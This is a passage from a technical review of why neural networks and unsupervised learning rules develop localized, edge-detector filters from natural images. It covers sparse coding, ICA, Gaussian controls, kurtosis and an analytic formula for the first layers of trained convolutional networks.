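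The choice of function had a visible but smaller effect than the number of units. Brito and Gerstner compared the quadratic rectifier, the linear rectifier and the function that follows from a fixed penalty for any nonzero response. The fixed-penalty function gave somewhat shorter filters, while going from 50 to 1,000 units changed the mix substantially for every function. How much larger the second effect is is hard to say, because they compare plots of filter length against width and give no summary statistic. The results still rule out the strict form of level 3 (the exact mix), since the same prepared images and the same function gave different mixes in networks of different sizes.

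### Incomplete whitening

The filter that Olshausen and Field used for preprocessing whitens images only roughly. It multiplies the amplitude of each spatial frequency f by

f · exp(−(f/200)⁴),

where f is in cycles per image. The first factor would whiten photographs whose amplitude falls off exactly as 1/f, and the second reduces fine detail, which often contains noise. In these photographs, however, the amplitude falls off approximately as 1/f to the power 1.2. Considering only the first factor, a wave four times as broad as another still has 1.7 times its variance after filtering, compared with 28 times before. The second factor adds to the imbalance by removing 86% of the variance at 200 cycles per image.

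When Brito and Gerstner repeated their simulations with this filter, small networks no longer learned edge detectors. With all three functions, the small networks instead learned filters that extended over most of the patch and resembled principal components. A network of 1,000 units learned smaller filters, some of them more localized. The quadratic rectifier gave longer filters than the linear rectifier, and the fixed penalty gave shorter ones, but these differences were again minor compared with the effects of whitening and network size.

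The theory explains both results. The remaining differences in variance make principal components the best filters for a unit on its own. Only a few units can learn these, because inhibition discourages similar responses. In a large network, most units have to learn other filters, and localized ones become worthwhile because of their higher-order statistics.

This test kept the photographs the same, unlike Bell and Sejnowski's earlier test of preprocessing. The result concerns level 2, because a fairly small imbalance between frequencies determined whether a small network learned localized filters. It also clarifies an older idea that sparse coding needs more units than pixels to produce edge detectors. A single unit is enough if the patches are fully whitened, but a large network becomes important when whitening is incomplete.

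### Other algorithms on the same kind of images

These simulations all use variants of one learning rule, so they don't show whether other kinds of learning would give the same filters. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues compared five algorithms on whitened patches from ten outdoor photographs. The algorithms were ICA, sparse coding, a sparse autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input from a layer of rarely active units), a restricted Boltzmann machine (which models the probability of each patch with hidden on-off units) and k-means clustering.

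All five algorithms learned localized filters, each sensitive to a limited band of spatial frequencies, over a wide range of settings. Saxe and colleagues compared these filters with recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques. For every algorithm, the distributions of length, aspect ratio and tuning width roughly matched the recordings, but the preferred spatial frequencies did not. None of the algorithms produced the blob-like receptive fields, with just one excitatory region, that some of the neurons have.

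This similarity extends to some features of the mix, and so to level 3, but the method may exaggerate it. Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models and, for each of five algorithms, reported the settings that best matched the neural data. Fitting the algorithms to the same target tends to make their results more alike. But this cannot explain why none of them produced blobs, because the target included blobs. The missing blobs are therefore better evidence of a shared constraint than the features that the algorithms did reproduce.

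K-means looks the least like a Hebbian rule. It assigns each patch to the nearest of K centroids, moves each centroid to the average of its patches, and repeats. The centroids can be viewed as images, just as filters can. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) ran k-means and three other methods on small patches from CIFAR-10, with and without whitening. On whitened patches, k-means produced sharply localized filters, very similar to those of a sparse autoencoder and a sparse Boltzmann machine. They attribute this to the whitening, since k-means did not produce such filters on raw patches. The autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine learned Gabor-like filters even from raw patches, though less clearly.

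K-means is sensitive to whitening because it uses ordinary distance to compare patches. In the earlier example of two correlated pixels, their sum contributes 95% of the average squared distance between two patches, so k-means mostly groups patches by overall brightness. After whitening, the sum and the difference contribute equally. Coates and colleagues normalized the brightness and contrast of each patch beforehand, but this does not remove the correlations between neighbouring pixels.

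Their experiments also show that the usefulness of filters depends on more than their shape. They described each image using 1,600 centroids as filters and trained a linear classifier on the result. When only the nearest centroid responded to each patch, the classifier reached 68.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When every centroid closer than average responded, more strongly the closer it was, accuracy rose to 77.9%. Both versions obtained their centroids by the same clustering procedure, so the gain came from how the network used its filters.

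### Changing the input

Agreement between algorithms is indirect evidence for the influence of images. A more direct test is to keep the algorithm and change the images. Brito and Gerstner did this with a model of strabismus, a condition in which the two eyes point in different directions. Each input was two unrelated patches side by side, one for each eye, and the unit learned an edge detector that used only one eye. When both eyes received the same patch, the unit learned similar edge detectors for both.

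They also applied the rule to inputs other than pixels. A unit trained on 400-millisecond segments of recorded speech, divided into 20 frequency bands, learned a filter localized in both time and frequency. Another simulation modelled the second visual area (V2), which receives much of its input from V1. The unit received the outputs of 512 model V1 cells, with eight orientations at each of 64 positions, and learned to combine a single orientation across neighbouring positions. In each of the speech, V2 and strabismus simulations, all five functions ranked the learned filter above a random pattern and one other pattern. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for photographs, because each learned filter was compared with only two alternatives and the learned filters came from only one of the functions.

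Saxe and colleagues simulated experiments in which animals grew up with unusual sensory input. In one, kittens wore goggles that blurred all but one orientation, and their visual cortex developed far more neurons tuned to that orientation than usual. Saxe and colleagues filtered photographs to mimic the goggles and mixed patches from them with normal ones. All five algorithms learned more filters than usual at the orientation the goggles left sharp. This is evidence at level 3, since changing the images changed how many filters had each orientation. Saxe and colleagues chose the proportion of filtered patches to fit the animal data, so only the direction of the change is a prediction.

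The same algorithms responded similarly to changes in sound and touch. After Saxe and colleagues added a pulsed 4 kHz tone to natural sounds, the algorithms learned more filters for that frequency. For touch, volunteers wearing gloves grasped objects covered in powder, which marked the points of contact. Normally the learned filters covered a single finger. When two fingers of the glove were joined, all the algorithms learned some filters that covered both, as neurons did in monkeys with two surgically joined fingers.

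### Hard and soft sparseness

Saxe and colleagues suggest that their five algorithms gave such similar results because all of them learn sparse descriptions that preserve information about the input. Other goals can also lead to edge detectors. Rao and Ballard (1998), in *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code*, obtained them from natural images with a code designed to tolerate shifts of the image. But even two versions of sparseness can lead to clearly different sets of filters.

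Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, distinguish soft from hard sparseness. Models of both kinds minimize the sparse coding objective from the previous section, extended to many units, with θ as the weight of the penalty. Soft sparseness uses a smooth penalty, such as log(1 + b²/σ²), where b is a unit's activity and σ sets its scale. This keeps most activities small but usually not exactly zero. Hard sparseness adds a fixed penalty θ for each active unit, however strong its activity. A unit with activity b can lower the reconstruction error by at most b²/2, so it is worth using only if |b| is greater than √(2θ), or 0.79 for the value θ = 0.31 in their main simulation.

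Rehn and Sommer trained both models on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, with three times as many units as pixels and preprocessing like that of Olshausen and Field. The soft model learned a narrow range of edge detectors. The hard model also learned round blobs and filters with many stripes, and its mix of filters was much closer to recordings from macaque V1. Rehn and Sommer attribute this to the small number of active units. Each unit in the hard model learns from a small, carefully selected group of patches, so the units can specialize in more varied patterns.

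As in the study by Saxe and colleagues, they chose θ for each model by comparing the model with the neural data. This strengthens the contrast, because the soft model did not match the recordings even with θ chosen this way. The exact size of the difference is less certain because they excluded filters that they could not fit reliably, which left only 302 filters from the soft model and 447 from the hard one in their plots.

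This is good evidence against the strict form of level 3, because the photographs, preprocessing and number of units were the same. It also limits level 2 somewhat, since round blobs have no orientation. Kurtosis would not have predicted the result, because when Rehn and Sommer applied the learned filters to patches without competition between units, the responses had a kurtosis of 6.6 in the soft model and 5.4 in the hard one. The difference was large only after the units had competed, when their activities had a kurtosis of 197 in the soft model and 287 in the hard one.

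Brito and Gerstner also tested a hard penalty and found that it shortened the filters only modestly. Their conclusion most likely differs from Rehn and Sommer's because the two networks handle competition between units differently. Brito and Gerstner's network uses a hard response function for each unit and inhibition that decorrelates the units, while Rehn and Sommer's searches for a small set of units that together reconstruct the patch well. The two studies also differ in whitening, so this explanation remains uncertain. A soft penalty proportional to activity can produce a similar range of filter shapes if the network has about four times as many units as pixels, so hard sparseness is not strictly necessary for variety.

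### Noise and the cost of activity

Noise can remove orientation from the filters altogether. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, model units whose input and output are both noisy. Unit j computes

rⱼ = fⱼ(wⱼ·(x + nₓ)) + nᵣ,

where nₓ is noise in the pixels, nᵣ is noise in the response and fⱼ is an increasing function that the unit learns along with its filter. (This fⱼ is a response curve and differs from the effective nonlinearity f.) Training maximizes

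I(X;R) − Σⱼ λⱼ⟨rⱼ⟩.

The first term is the mutual information between images and responses, which measures how much the responses reduce uncertainty about the image. The second is a penalty on activity, which represents the energy neurons use to fire.

The model had 100 units and was trained on 16 × 16-pixel patches of unwhitened photographs. In the main simulation, the standard deviation was 1 for the pixels, 0.4 for the input noise and 2 (twice the average response) for the output noise. The filters became spots with a contrasting surround, as in the retina. Forty-one units responded to a light centre and the rest to a dark one, and the light-centred filters were larger. Different random starting weights gave similar results.

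When both input and response noise were very low, the same method learned localized oriented filters. When only the input noise was reduced, the filters became smaller but remained round. Orientation therefore also depended on the response noise, which is part of the network, whereas input noise could count as part of the images or the preprocessing. This is the clearest of these results against level 2 as a general rule.

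Karklin and Simoncelli also tested whether the round filters were better under noise or just easier to learn. They fixed the filters, readjusted the response functions and measured the information the network transmitted. In noisy conditions, the oriented filters from the low-noise network transmitted about 10 bits less per image than the round ones at the same level of activity. To transmit the same information, the oriented filters needed about 50% more spikes.

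Second-order statistics are probably the reason. When noise is strong, the network concentrates on the directions in patch space with the most signal instead of representing all of them. The broad waves have far more variance than fine detail, so they remain measurable when noise hides the rest. Higher-order structure then matters less. The round filters resemble those from symmetric whitening, which also depend only on variances and correlations.

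The result shows that a model that learns from natural images can learn filters other than the edge detectors and random patterns that Brito and Gerstner describe for whitened photographs. It does not contradict the theory of nonlinear Hebbian learning, because that theory assumes that each unit maximizes an average of F over its own responses, whereas mutual information depends on the responses of all the units together and on the noise.

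### Learning from unwhitened photographs

Karklin and Simoncelli's low-noise simulation also shows that edge detectors can be learned without first whitening the input. When noise is low, redundant responses waste capacity, so maximizing information itself discourages correlations between units. Brito and Gerstner (2024) show that a single unit can also learn them without whitening if its learning rule ignores second-order correlations, as described in the previous section.

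They tested this in a network of 64 spiking neurons, using unwhitened patches of 16 × 16 pixels. One group of inputs fired for light pixels and another for dark pixels, and neighbouring inputs were strongly correlated. The neurons learned by the triplet rule. Without inhibition between them, the neurons developed localized receptive fields with light and dark regions. The shapes of these fields varied because the starting weights were random. Adding inhibition made little difference to the shapes, though it ensures that the neurons learn different ones from each other.

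Brito and Gerstner (2024) then replaced the weakening term with one that depends on the size of each weight and the receiving neuron's activity, but not on the input's activity. Without inhibition, every neuron now learned a pattern that covered the whole patch, like a principal component. Adding inhibition made the receptive fields smaller, but they were still not fully localized.

The original triplet rule succeeded on unwhitened images, which weakens one of the main qualifications to level 2, the need for whitening. But both versions of the rule strengthened synapses in the same way and received the same photographs, so predicting the filters from unwhitened images also requires knowing the rule's term for weakening synapses.

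## Which image statistics produce localized filters

Photographs contain many kinds of statistical structure, so simulations with photographs cannot easily show which kind makes filters localized. Synthetic images make this easier to test because researchers can change one statistic and keep the others fixed. Recent experiments with synthetic images also train networks on labelled tasks, which makes them more similar to AlexNet than the unsupervised models are.

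### Learning to distinguish two textures

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network to distinguish two kinds of synthetic texture. The network was fully connected, so each of its 100 hidden units had a separate weight for every pixel of the 28 × 28 image, and nothing in the architecture favoured small filters.

To make an image, they first drew a Gaussian value z for each pixel, with a correlation of exp(−d²/ξ²) between pixels d apart in the same row. The correlation length ξ was 2.8 pixels for one class and 5.6 for the other, so values three pixels apart had a correlation of 0.32 or 0.75. They then computed each pixel as

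x = erf(gz/√2) / Z(g),

where erf is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and Z(g) scales the variance to 1. The gain g controls how sharp the image is. If g is small, the curve is almost straight over the relevant range, and the image stays close to Gaussian and looks blurry. If g is 3, a z of 0.5 gives 1.03 and a z of 2 gives only 1.18, so much of the image consists of nearly uniform light and dark areas with sharp borders.

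They measured localization with the inverse participation ratio,

IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)².

A filter with a single nonzero weight has an IPR of 1, and a filter with n equal nonzero weights has an IPR of 1/n. A sinusoid that fills all 784 pixels has an IPR of about 0.002. The IPR measures how few weights are large but not whether they are close together, so identifying localized filters also requires looking at them.

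After training, the network classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of the hidden units had localized filters and detected the texture with the longer correlations. The other half had filters made of a few high-frequency waves that covered the whole image, even though the images had sharp edges.

### The Gaussian control

Ingrosso and Goldt repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that had the same covariance as the original images in each class. They matched the covariance of the final pixels x rather than that of z, because the S-shaped curve changes the correlations. The new images therefore differed from the originals only in their higher-order statistics.

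The network's accuracy was slightly lower on the Gaussian images, and none of its filters were localized. They were all combinations of waves, and their IPR stayed near zero throughout training.

This is strong evidence that higher-order statistics caused the localization, because the labels, architecture and optimizer were the same. The task also did not require a network to use edges, since it could perform almost as well using only pairwise correlations.

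In a smaller, one-dimensional version with 400 pixels and eight hidden units, the networks trained on the two kinds of images at first made equally large errors. A theory that treats each unit's weighted sum as Gaussian predicted the errors correctly until about 40,000 training steps, when the filters started to become localized. Pairwise correlations therefore dominated early learning, and higher-order statistics became important later.

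Building small filters into the architecture made little difference to the result. When Ingrosso and Goldt trained a convolutional network on a one-dimensional version of the task, its filters strongly resembled the localized filters of the fully connected network for filter sizes from 9 to 59 pixels.

To find the cause more precisely, they analysed a single unit with a simplified response curve. Its average weight change has the form

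dw/dt = αCw + β ΔT(w, w, w),

averaged over the two classes. C is the covariance of the pixels, and α and β are coefficients, of which α also depends on the class and the current weights. ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant, which is the part of the correlations among four pixels that pairwise correlations do not explain. It is zero for Gaussian images, and the remaining term leads to filters made of only a few sinusoids.

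Removing the ΔT term from the equation eliminated localization at every gain. When the term was included, the filters became more localized as the gain increased. Their width closely followed that of the strongest pattern in ΔT, which can be computed from the images before training. Ocker and Buice had found a similar connection between such patterns and unsupervised Hebbian learning.

### The same control with photographs

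Fully connected networks don't normally develop localized filters when they learn to classify photographs, but repeated pruning can produce them. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 32 × 32 pixel versions of ImageNet photographs, deleted the 30% of weights closest to zero, and reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training. After ten rounds, 2.8% of the weights were left, and these connected many of the hidden units to compact groups of neighbouring pixels.

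When Redman and colleagues used Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance as the photographs, the remaining weights were scattered with no obvious structure. This extends the result to real image statistics, but the comparison is less controlled than the one with textures because Gaussian images contain no object outlines, so the network also has to distinguish the classes differently.

Pruning also contributes to the localization. Deleting the same share of weights in a single round gave noisier and less compact groups on the same photographs. The training procedure therefore affected how localized the filters became, although the photographs made localized filters possible.

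### How a single filter becomes localized

*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) derives an equation for the early growth of a filter in a similar task. The unit computes w·x and sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the squared error between its output and a label, which is 1 for images with long correlations and 0 for images with short ones.

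An image with the label 1 adds x to the weight change whenever w·x is positive. This is a nonlinear Hebbian rule in which f is a step function, equal to 0 for negative sums and 1 for positive ones. The rest of the weight change depends only on covariances and mainly limits the size of the weights. The resulting equation is

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(a) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

where τ is the learning rate and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the two classes. If the pixels have unit variance, aᵢ is the correlation between pixel i and the weighted sum w·x in the class with label 1. It is high where the filter already has large weights nearby.

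Lufkin and colleagues call φ the amplifier because it converts this correlation into growth. Its formula is

φ(a) = ⟨X erf(X a / √(2(1 − a²)))⟩,

where X is the value of a single pixel. For small a, this is approximately

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) · (a − (κ − 3)a³/6),

where κ is the kurtosis of the pixel values. The table compares the growth for a weakly correlated pixel (a = 0.2) and a strongly correlated one (a = 0.8).

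| Pixel values | Excess kurtosis | φ(0.2) | φ(0.8) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only −1 and 1 | −2 | 0.162 | 0.818 | 5.1 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.160 | 0.638 | 4.0 |
| Laplace | 3 | 0.157 | 0.554 | 3.5 |

For Gaussian pixels, φ is linear, so a pixel with four times the correlation gets four times the growth. When pixels can only be −1 or 1, the stronger region gets an extra advantage, which increases as the region grows until the filter has one dominant bump. Heavy-tailed pixel values have the opposite effect and keep the filter spread out.

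The derivation assumes that distant pixels are nearly independent, that every position has the same statistics, and that each image is as common as its negative. It also treats the weighted sum as Gaussian once the value of one pixel is known. This last approximation fails when a few weights dominate, but by then the outcome is usually clear. The equation predicted the exact position of the final bump in 26 of 28 runs with different starting weights.

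Lufkin and colleagues tested the role of kurtosis with three kinds of one-dimensional images. The first came from the Ising model, in which every pixel is −1 or 1 and neighbouring pixels tend to have the same value. The second was the textures of Ingrosso and Goldt, whose excess kurtosis ranges from −2 at high gain to 0 at low gain. For the third, Lufkin and colleagues drew correlated Gaussian values and converted them to a distribution whose excess kurtosis they could adjust, including to positive values.

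Images with clearly negative excess kurtosis gave localized filters, and images with positive excess kurtosis gave waves. The inverse participation ratio (IPR), which measures localization, varied with kurtosis in almost the same way for both kinds of images with adjustable kurtosis, and it hardly changed across 30 sets of starting weights. With fixed output weights, networks with ten hidden units also learned sharply localized filters when the excess kurtosis was −0.93 and slow waves when it was 3.28. When the output weights could change too, some filters remained waves even on images that favoured localization.

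These results explain only part of level 2 (localized and oriented shapes), because the filters had no preferred orientation. The learned filters developed separate subregions when Lufkin and colleagues first passed the images through a filter with a bright centre and a dark surround. This is another effect of preprocessing. In 2025, Ricci and colleagues still described producing localized and oriented filters from synthetic data as an open challenge.

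### Non-Gaussian images that produce only waves

Higher-order structure is necessary for localization in these experiments, but it is not sufficient. Elliptical distributions are a counterexample. They include the Gaussian and many distributions with much heavier tails, and each of them has the form

x = RΛu.

Here u is a random direction, Λ is a fixed matrix that introduces correlations, and R is a random size that does not depend on u. One example is Gaussian noise whose contrast varies from image to image.

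Nonlinear Hebbian learning cannot find localized filters in such data. Whitening removes the effect of Λ and leaves a cloud of points that looks the same from every direction. Every filter of length 1 then has the same distribution of responses, and therefore the same average of F. This is true for any F, so changing the nonlinearity cannot make the learning rule favor one filter over another.

Suppose the images are white Gaussian noise multiplied by a random contrast, and the square of the contrast is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. The responses of any filter then have a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 3 × (0.2² + 1.8²)/2 = 4.92. An edge detector and a filter with random weights therefore both have an excess kurtosis of 1.92. Learning needs a difference in kurtosis between filters, so a high value shared by all of them doesn't help.

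Lufkin and colleagues prove a similar result for their supervised unit without whitening. All weighted sums of elliptical data have distributions of the same shape, differing only in variance. The unit's average output is therefore a constant times √(w·Σ₁w), and the weight change depends only on the two covariances. At each spatial frequency, learning can stop only if the filter has no component there or if the ratio of the two classes' variances has one particular value. This ratio normally differs between frequencies, so the filter ends up with only one frequency, making it a sinusoid.

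They confirmed this with three elliptical distributions. One was a 40-dimensional Student's t-distribution, for which the weighted sums have infinite kurtosis, yet the unit still learned a wave. The best-fitting sinusoids differed from the learned filters by less than 10% in all three cases.

### Kurtosis of pixels and of filter outputs

Lufkin and colleagues find that localization requires the values of a single pixel to have a light-tailed distribution. Sparse coding rewards heavy tails in a different distribution, that of a filter's output, which combines many pixels.

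Independent pixels show how the two are related. The formula for mixtures of independent signals, given earlier for ICA, implies that

excess kurtosis of the output = excess kurtosis of a pixel × IPR of the filter.

If every pixel is either −1 or 1, the output of a filter that uses one pixel has an excess kurtosis of −2. Averaging 4 pixels gives −0.5, and averaging 100 gives −0.02. A localized filter therefore has the least Gaussian output, with the same kind of tails, light or heavy, as the pixels.

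Whether a learning rule favours the localized filter depends on whether it rewards heavy-tailed or light-tailed responses. For the supervised unit, f is a step function, so the average of F is half the mean absolute response. At unit variance, this average is 0.50 for a response of −1 or 1, 0.40 for a Gaussian and 0.35 for a Laplace variable. Training therefore favours light-tailed responses, which localized filters produce only if the pixels have light tails.

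FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, can find both kinds of non-Gaussian output. When Lufkin and colleagues ran it on data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, it learned localized filters, although their theory predicts that the supervised unit would learn waves on such data. The same images can therefore produce differently shaped filters under different objectives, which contradicts a general form of level 2.

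Neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated, so the signs of a filter's weights also affect the kurtosis of its output. If two neighbouring pixels are each −1 or 1 and agree 90% of the time, their sum, which measures brightness, is usually −2 or 2. It has light tails, with an excess kurtosis of −1.89. Changing the sign of one weight gives their difference, which detects an edge. The difference is usually 0 and has heavy tails, with an excess kurtosis of 7.

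This also helps explain why kurtosis changed in opposite directions in two experiments. As filters became localized on the synthetic textures, the excess kurtosis of their outputs fell below zero. In the pruned networks that Redman and colleagues trained on photographs, it rose above zero, increasing in almost every round. Both changes moved the outputs further from a Gaussian distribution. Random pruning did not increase the kurtosis, so having fewer weights was not enough to cause the increase.

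### How heavy the tails are in photographs

*Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2026) measures filter outputs on several large collections of photographs and satellite images. The filters include 64 from AlexNet's first layer and 42 Gabor filters. The study fits each set of outputs with a family of distributions in which one parameter, r, controls the tails and another controls the peak.

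A Laplace distribution has r = 1, and smaller positive values of r mean heavier tails. For most AlexNet filters, the best-fitting r was below about 0.3. In a simple version of the family, the probability density falls off as exp(−c|x|^p) with p = 2r/(1 + r). An r of 0.3 gives p = 0.46 and a kurtosis of about 32, compared with 6 for a Laplace distribution.

The Laplace distribution that Brito and Gerstner use to represent edge detectors is therefore probably too light-tailed for many real filters. The exact value of r is uncertain because the statistic used to choose the best fit is more sensitive to the peak than to the tails, and because different combinations of parameters can give nearly the same curve.

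On ordinary photographs, the family fitted 95% of the Gabor outputs well but only 58% of the AlexNet outputs. AlexNet's edge filters fitted best, while some of its other filters had outputs that were asymmetric or had several peaks.

Heavy tails alone also do not distinguish edge detectors from sinusoids. On satellite images of French farmland, the outputs of one group of sinusoids were heavy-tailed, with an estimated r of only 0.1. The fitted distributions are mixtures of Gaussians with different variances, as in the example of noise with varying contrast. If all filters shared the same variance on each patch, the distribution of patches would be elliptical, and every filter's outputs would have equally heavy tails.

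Ricci and colleagues used FastICA to find Gabor filters in ImageNet patches, then divided the average fourth power of these filters' outputs by that of random filters' outputs. On whitened elliptical data, the ratio would be 1. For a single Laplace signal hidden in Gaussian noise, they give a ratio of 2, and for photographs the ratio approached a higher value as the patches became larger. The estimate converged slowly, so the exact value is uncertain, but Gabor filters clearly stand out from random filters on photographs.

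### ICA and AlexNet

AlexNet's filters look similar to ICA filters. For this comparison, Ricci and colleagues used 100,000 patches of 64 × 64 pixels from ImageNet. They first kept only the 600 strongest principal components, which removed much of the fine detail, and then ran ICA with stochastic gradient descent, the kind of optimizer used to train deep networks.

The comparison is by eye and concerns the general type of filter. AlexNet's filters cover 11 × 11 pixels and the ICA filters cover 64 × 64, so the comparison cannot show whether the two methods would produce the same mix of sizes and frequencies. It supports level 2 but provides little evidence on level 3 (the exact mix).

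To measure the rise in kurtosis during training, Ricci and colleagues saved the first-layer weights of AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 at 50 points. They scaled each filter's outputs to unit variance and averaged the excess kurtosis over all filters. The average started close to zero and levelled off after about 10,000 steps, or about one pass through the training set at 128 images per step. AlexNet's Gabor filters first appeared during the rise and kept getting sharper afterwards.

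The timing is only limited evidence for a common cause. Gabor filters have heavy-tailed outputs on photographs however they arise, so kurtosis would rise when they form even if training did not favor non-Gaussian outputs. Filters that look alike are also only limited evidence for a common cause. Redman and colleagues found localized groups of weights that differed in detail from the ICA filters of the same photographs, and concluded that pruning does not simply approximate ICA.

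The Gaussian controls are better evidence that the images matter, because they changed the images directly. But the controls used fully connected networks, so they do not show that AlexNet's filters have the same cause.

### How much data learning needs

Even if the images favour a certain filter, an optimizer may need a lot of data to find it. Ricci and colleagues study this with d-dimensional data that are Gaussian in every direction except one, where a hidden signal of −1 or 1 is added to the noise. After whitening, the signal shows up only in higher-order statistics.

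The useful part of the average weight change is proportional to the cube of the overlap between the starting weights and the hidden direction, as in Brito's analysis of symmetric features. This overlap is about 1/√d here, so the useful part is about d^(−3/2). Averaging over n examples leaves random noise of about √(d/n). FastICA therefore needs about d⁴ examples to find the direction in one step, because the useful part is smaller than the noise until n reaches that size.

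Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with a new example at each step, needs only about d³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This agrees with the cubic growth in Brito's analysis. Smoothing the objective can reduce the number to about d², the fewest that researchers expect any efficient algorithm to need. The smoothed version averages the objective over a wide range of filters near the current one, which makes the signal easier to detect.

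Whether smoothing reduces the data requirement to d² also depends on the nonlinearity. It does with kurtosis as the objective, but with the standard FastICA functions the requirement stays at about d³. Two functions can therefore lead to the same filter but need very different amounts of data to find it.

For a greyscale patch of 12 × 12 pixels, d is 144. Ignoring constant factors, sample requirements of d², d³ and d⁴ are about 21,000, 3 million and 430 million examples. Yet Bell and Sejnowski obtained edge detectors from 17,595 patches of this size, using a different ICA algorithm. Ricci and colleagues likewise found that FastICA made no progress on ImageNet with 2d patches but quickly found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d².

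They tested two possible reasons why photographs are so much easier than the theory predicts. Third-order statistics could not explain it, because the standard FastICA functions are symmetric and do not respond to them. Replacing the hidden signal of −1 or 1 with a Laplace signal did not change the d⁴ requirement, although it caused larger fluctuations that may sometimes help. They suggest that the non-Gaussian structure of photographs is strong enough to compensate for an inefficient algorithm.

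## A formula for the first layer of trained convolutional networks

The Gaussian controls used fully connected networks. A more direct test for convolutional networks is to calculate a property of the first layer from the images and compare it with the same property in networks trained in the usual way. Chowers and Weiss do this for the energy profile, which is the filters' sensitivity to each principal component of the patches. Their formula contains the variance of each component, the step size and the number of training steps, but no labels.

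### Similar profiles in different networks

Chowers and Weiss use VGG11 in many of their experiments. Its first-layer filters cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels. Each patch has 27 values, which gives 27 principal components, so the energy profile is a list of 27 numbers. They compare two networks by the correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means the profiles have the same shape, whatever their overall scale.

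Before training, the filters are random and respond about equally to all components, so the profile is roughly flat. After training, it is low for the broadest and finest waves and highest in between. The table gives correlations for networks trained on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and on CelebA (photographs of faces). ResNet18 is a deeper network with connections that skip layers.

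| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Training changes the profile considerably, as the last row shows. Yet the trained profiles are similar even when the labels are random and the network can only memorize them. Usefulness for recognizing objects cannot explain this similarity, because random labels don't favor particular frequencies.

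However, changing the architecture or the labels lowers the correlation more than changing the starting weights does. On CIFAR-100, the correlation is 0.80 between networks with different architectures and 0.97 between networks with different starting weights. Even level 1 (sensitivity to each spatial frequency) therefore depends somewhat on factors other than the images.

### A network simple enough to solve

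To explain the similarity, Chowers and Weiss analysed a network with a single layer of K filters and no nonlinearity. The network averages each filter's responses over the whole image and sums these averages. Training changes only the filters, to minimize the mean squared error between this sum and the label.

Because everything is linear, the output depends only on two averages. If p̄ is the average patch of an image and w̄ is the average filter, the output is K p̄·w̄. Every filter gets the same update at each step. Leaving out constant factors, the average filter changes by

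Δw̄ = −η(Aw̄ − b),

where η is the step size, A is the covariance matrix of the average patches, and b is the mean of p̄ multiplied by the label.

Chowers and Weiss assume that different patches in an image are uncorrelated. A then has the same principal components as the individual patches, and its variances are proportional to theirs. Let λᵢ² be the variance of component uᵢ. Each component of the average filter now develops independently of the others. If it starts at zero, its value after t steps is

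w̄·uᵢ = (b·uᵢ) × (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ².

Each step covers a fraction ηλᵢ² of the remaining distance to the final value, so the network learns high-variance components first.

The labels enter only through b·uᵢ. The other main assumption is that the labels are uncorrelated with every component. With unlimited data, b·uᵢ would then be zero. In a finite dataset, some correlation remains by chance, and its typical contribution to b·uᵢ is proportional to λᵢ, because larger values produce larger chance sums. Replacing b·uᵢ by λᵢ gives the formula

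eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ.

The starting weights add another term, which approaches zero as they get smaller. In this model, the energy profile comes from fitting accidental correlations between images and labels, so true and random labels should lead to the same profile.

### A worked example

Suppose four components have variances of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and η is 0.5. In photographs, the first would be a broad wave and the last a very fine one. The table shows the formula's value after different numbers of steps.

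| Variance λ² | t = 1 | t = 20 | t = 200 | t → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.31 | 3.0 | 32 |

After one step, the filters are most sensitive to the component with the most variance. After 20 steps, the first component has reached its final value, the second is about two-thirds of the way there, and the others have barely changed. The profile therefore peaks at an intermediate frequency, as it does in real networks. With more training, the peak moves towards higher frequencies.

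If the step size is small enough for learning to converge, eᵢ is proportional to 1/λᵢ in the limit. The sensitivity to each component multiplied by that component's standard deviation is then the same for every component, which is whitening. After 20 steps, the four products are 1.0, 0.64, 0.095 and 0.01, so whitening is complete only for the strongest component.

For small steps, the peak lies where ηλ²t is about 1.26. Doubling either the step size η or the number of steps t moves the peak to a component with half the variance. The optimizer therefore determines where the peak falls among the variances, which come from the images.

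The linear network whitens its input only in a limited sense. Its filters' responses at different places in the image become uncorrelated, but the responses of different filters at the same place do not, because all the filters get the same updates and become practically identical if the starting weights are small. The model therefore cannot explain why a real first layer contains a variety of filters.

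### How well the formula fits

Real networks have many layers and nonlinearities, and they usually minimize a different loss, the cross-entropy between predicted and true classes. To apply the formula to them, Chowers and Weiss kept η constant and searched for the value of t that gave the best match.

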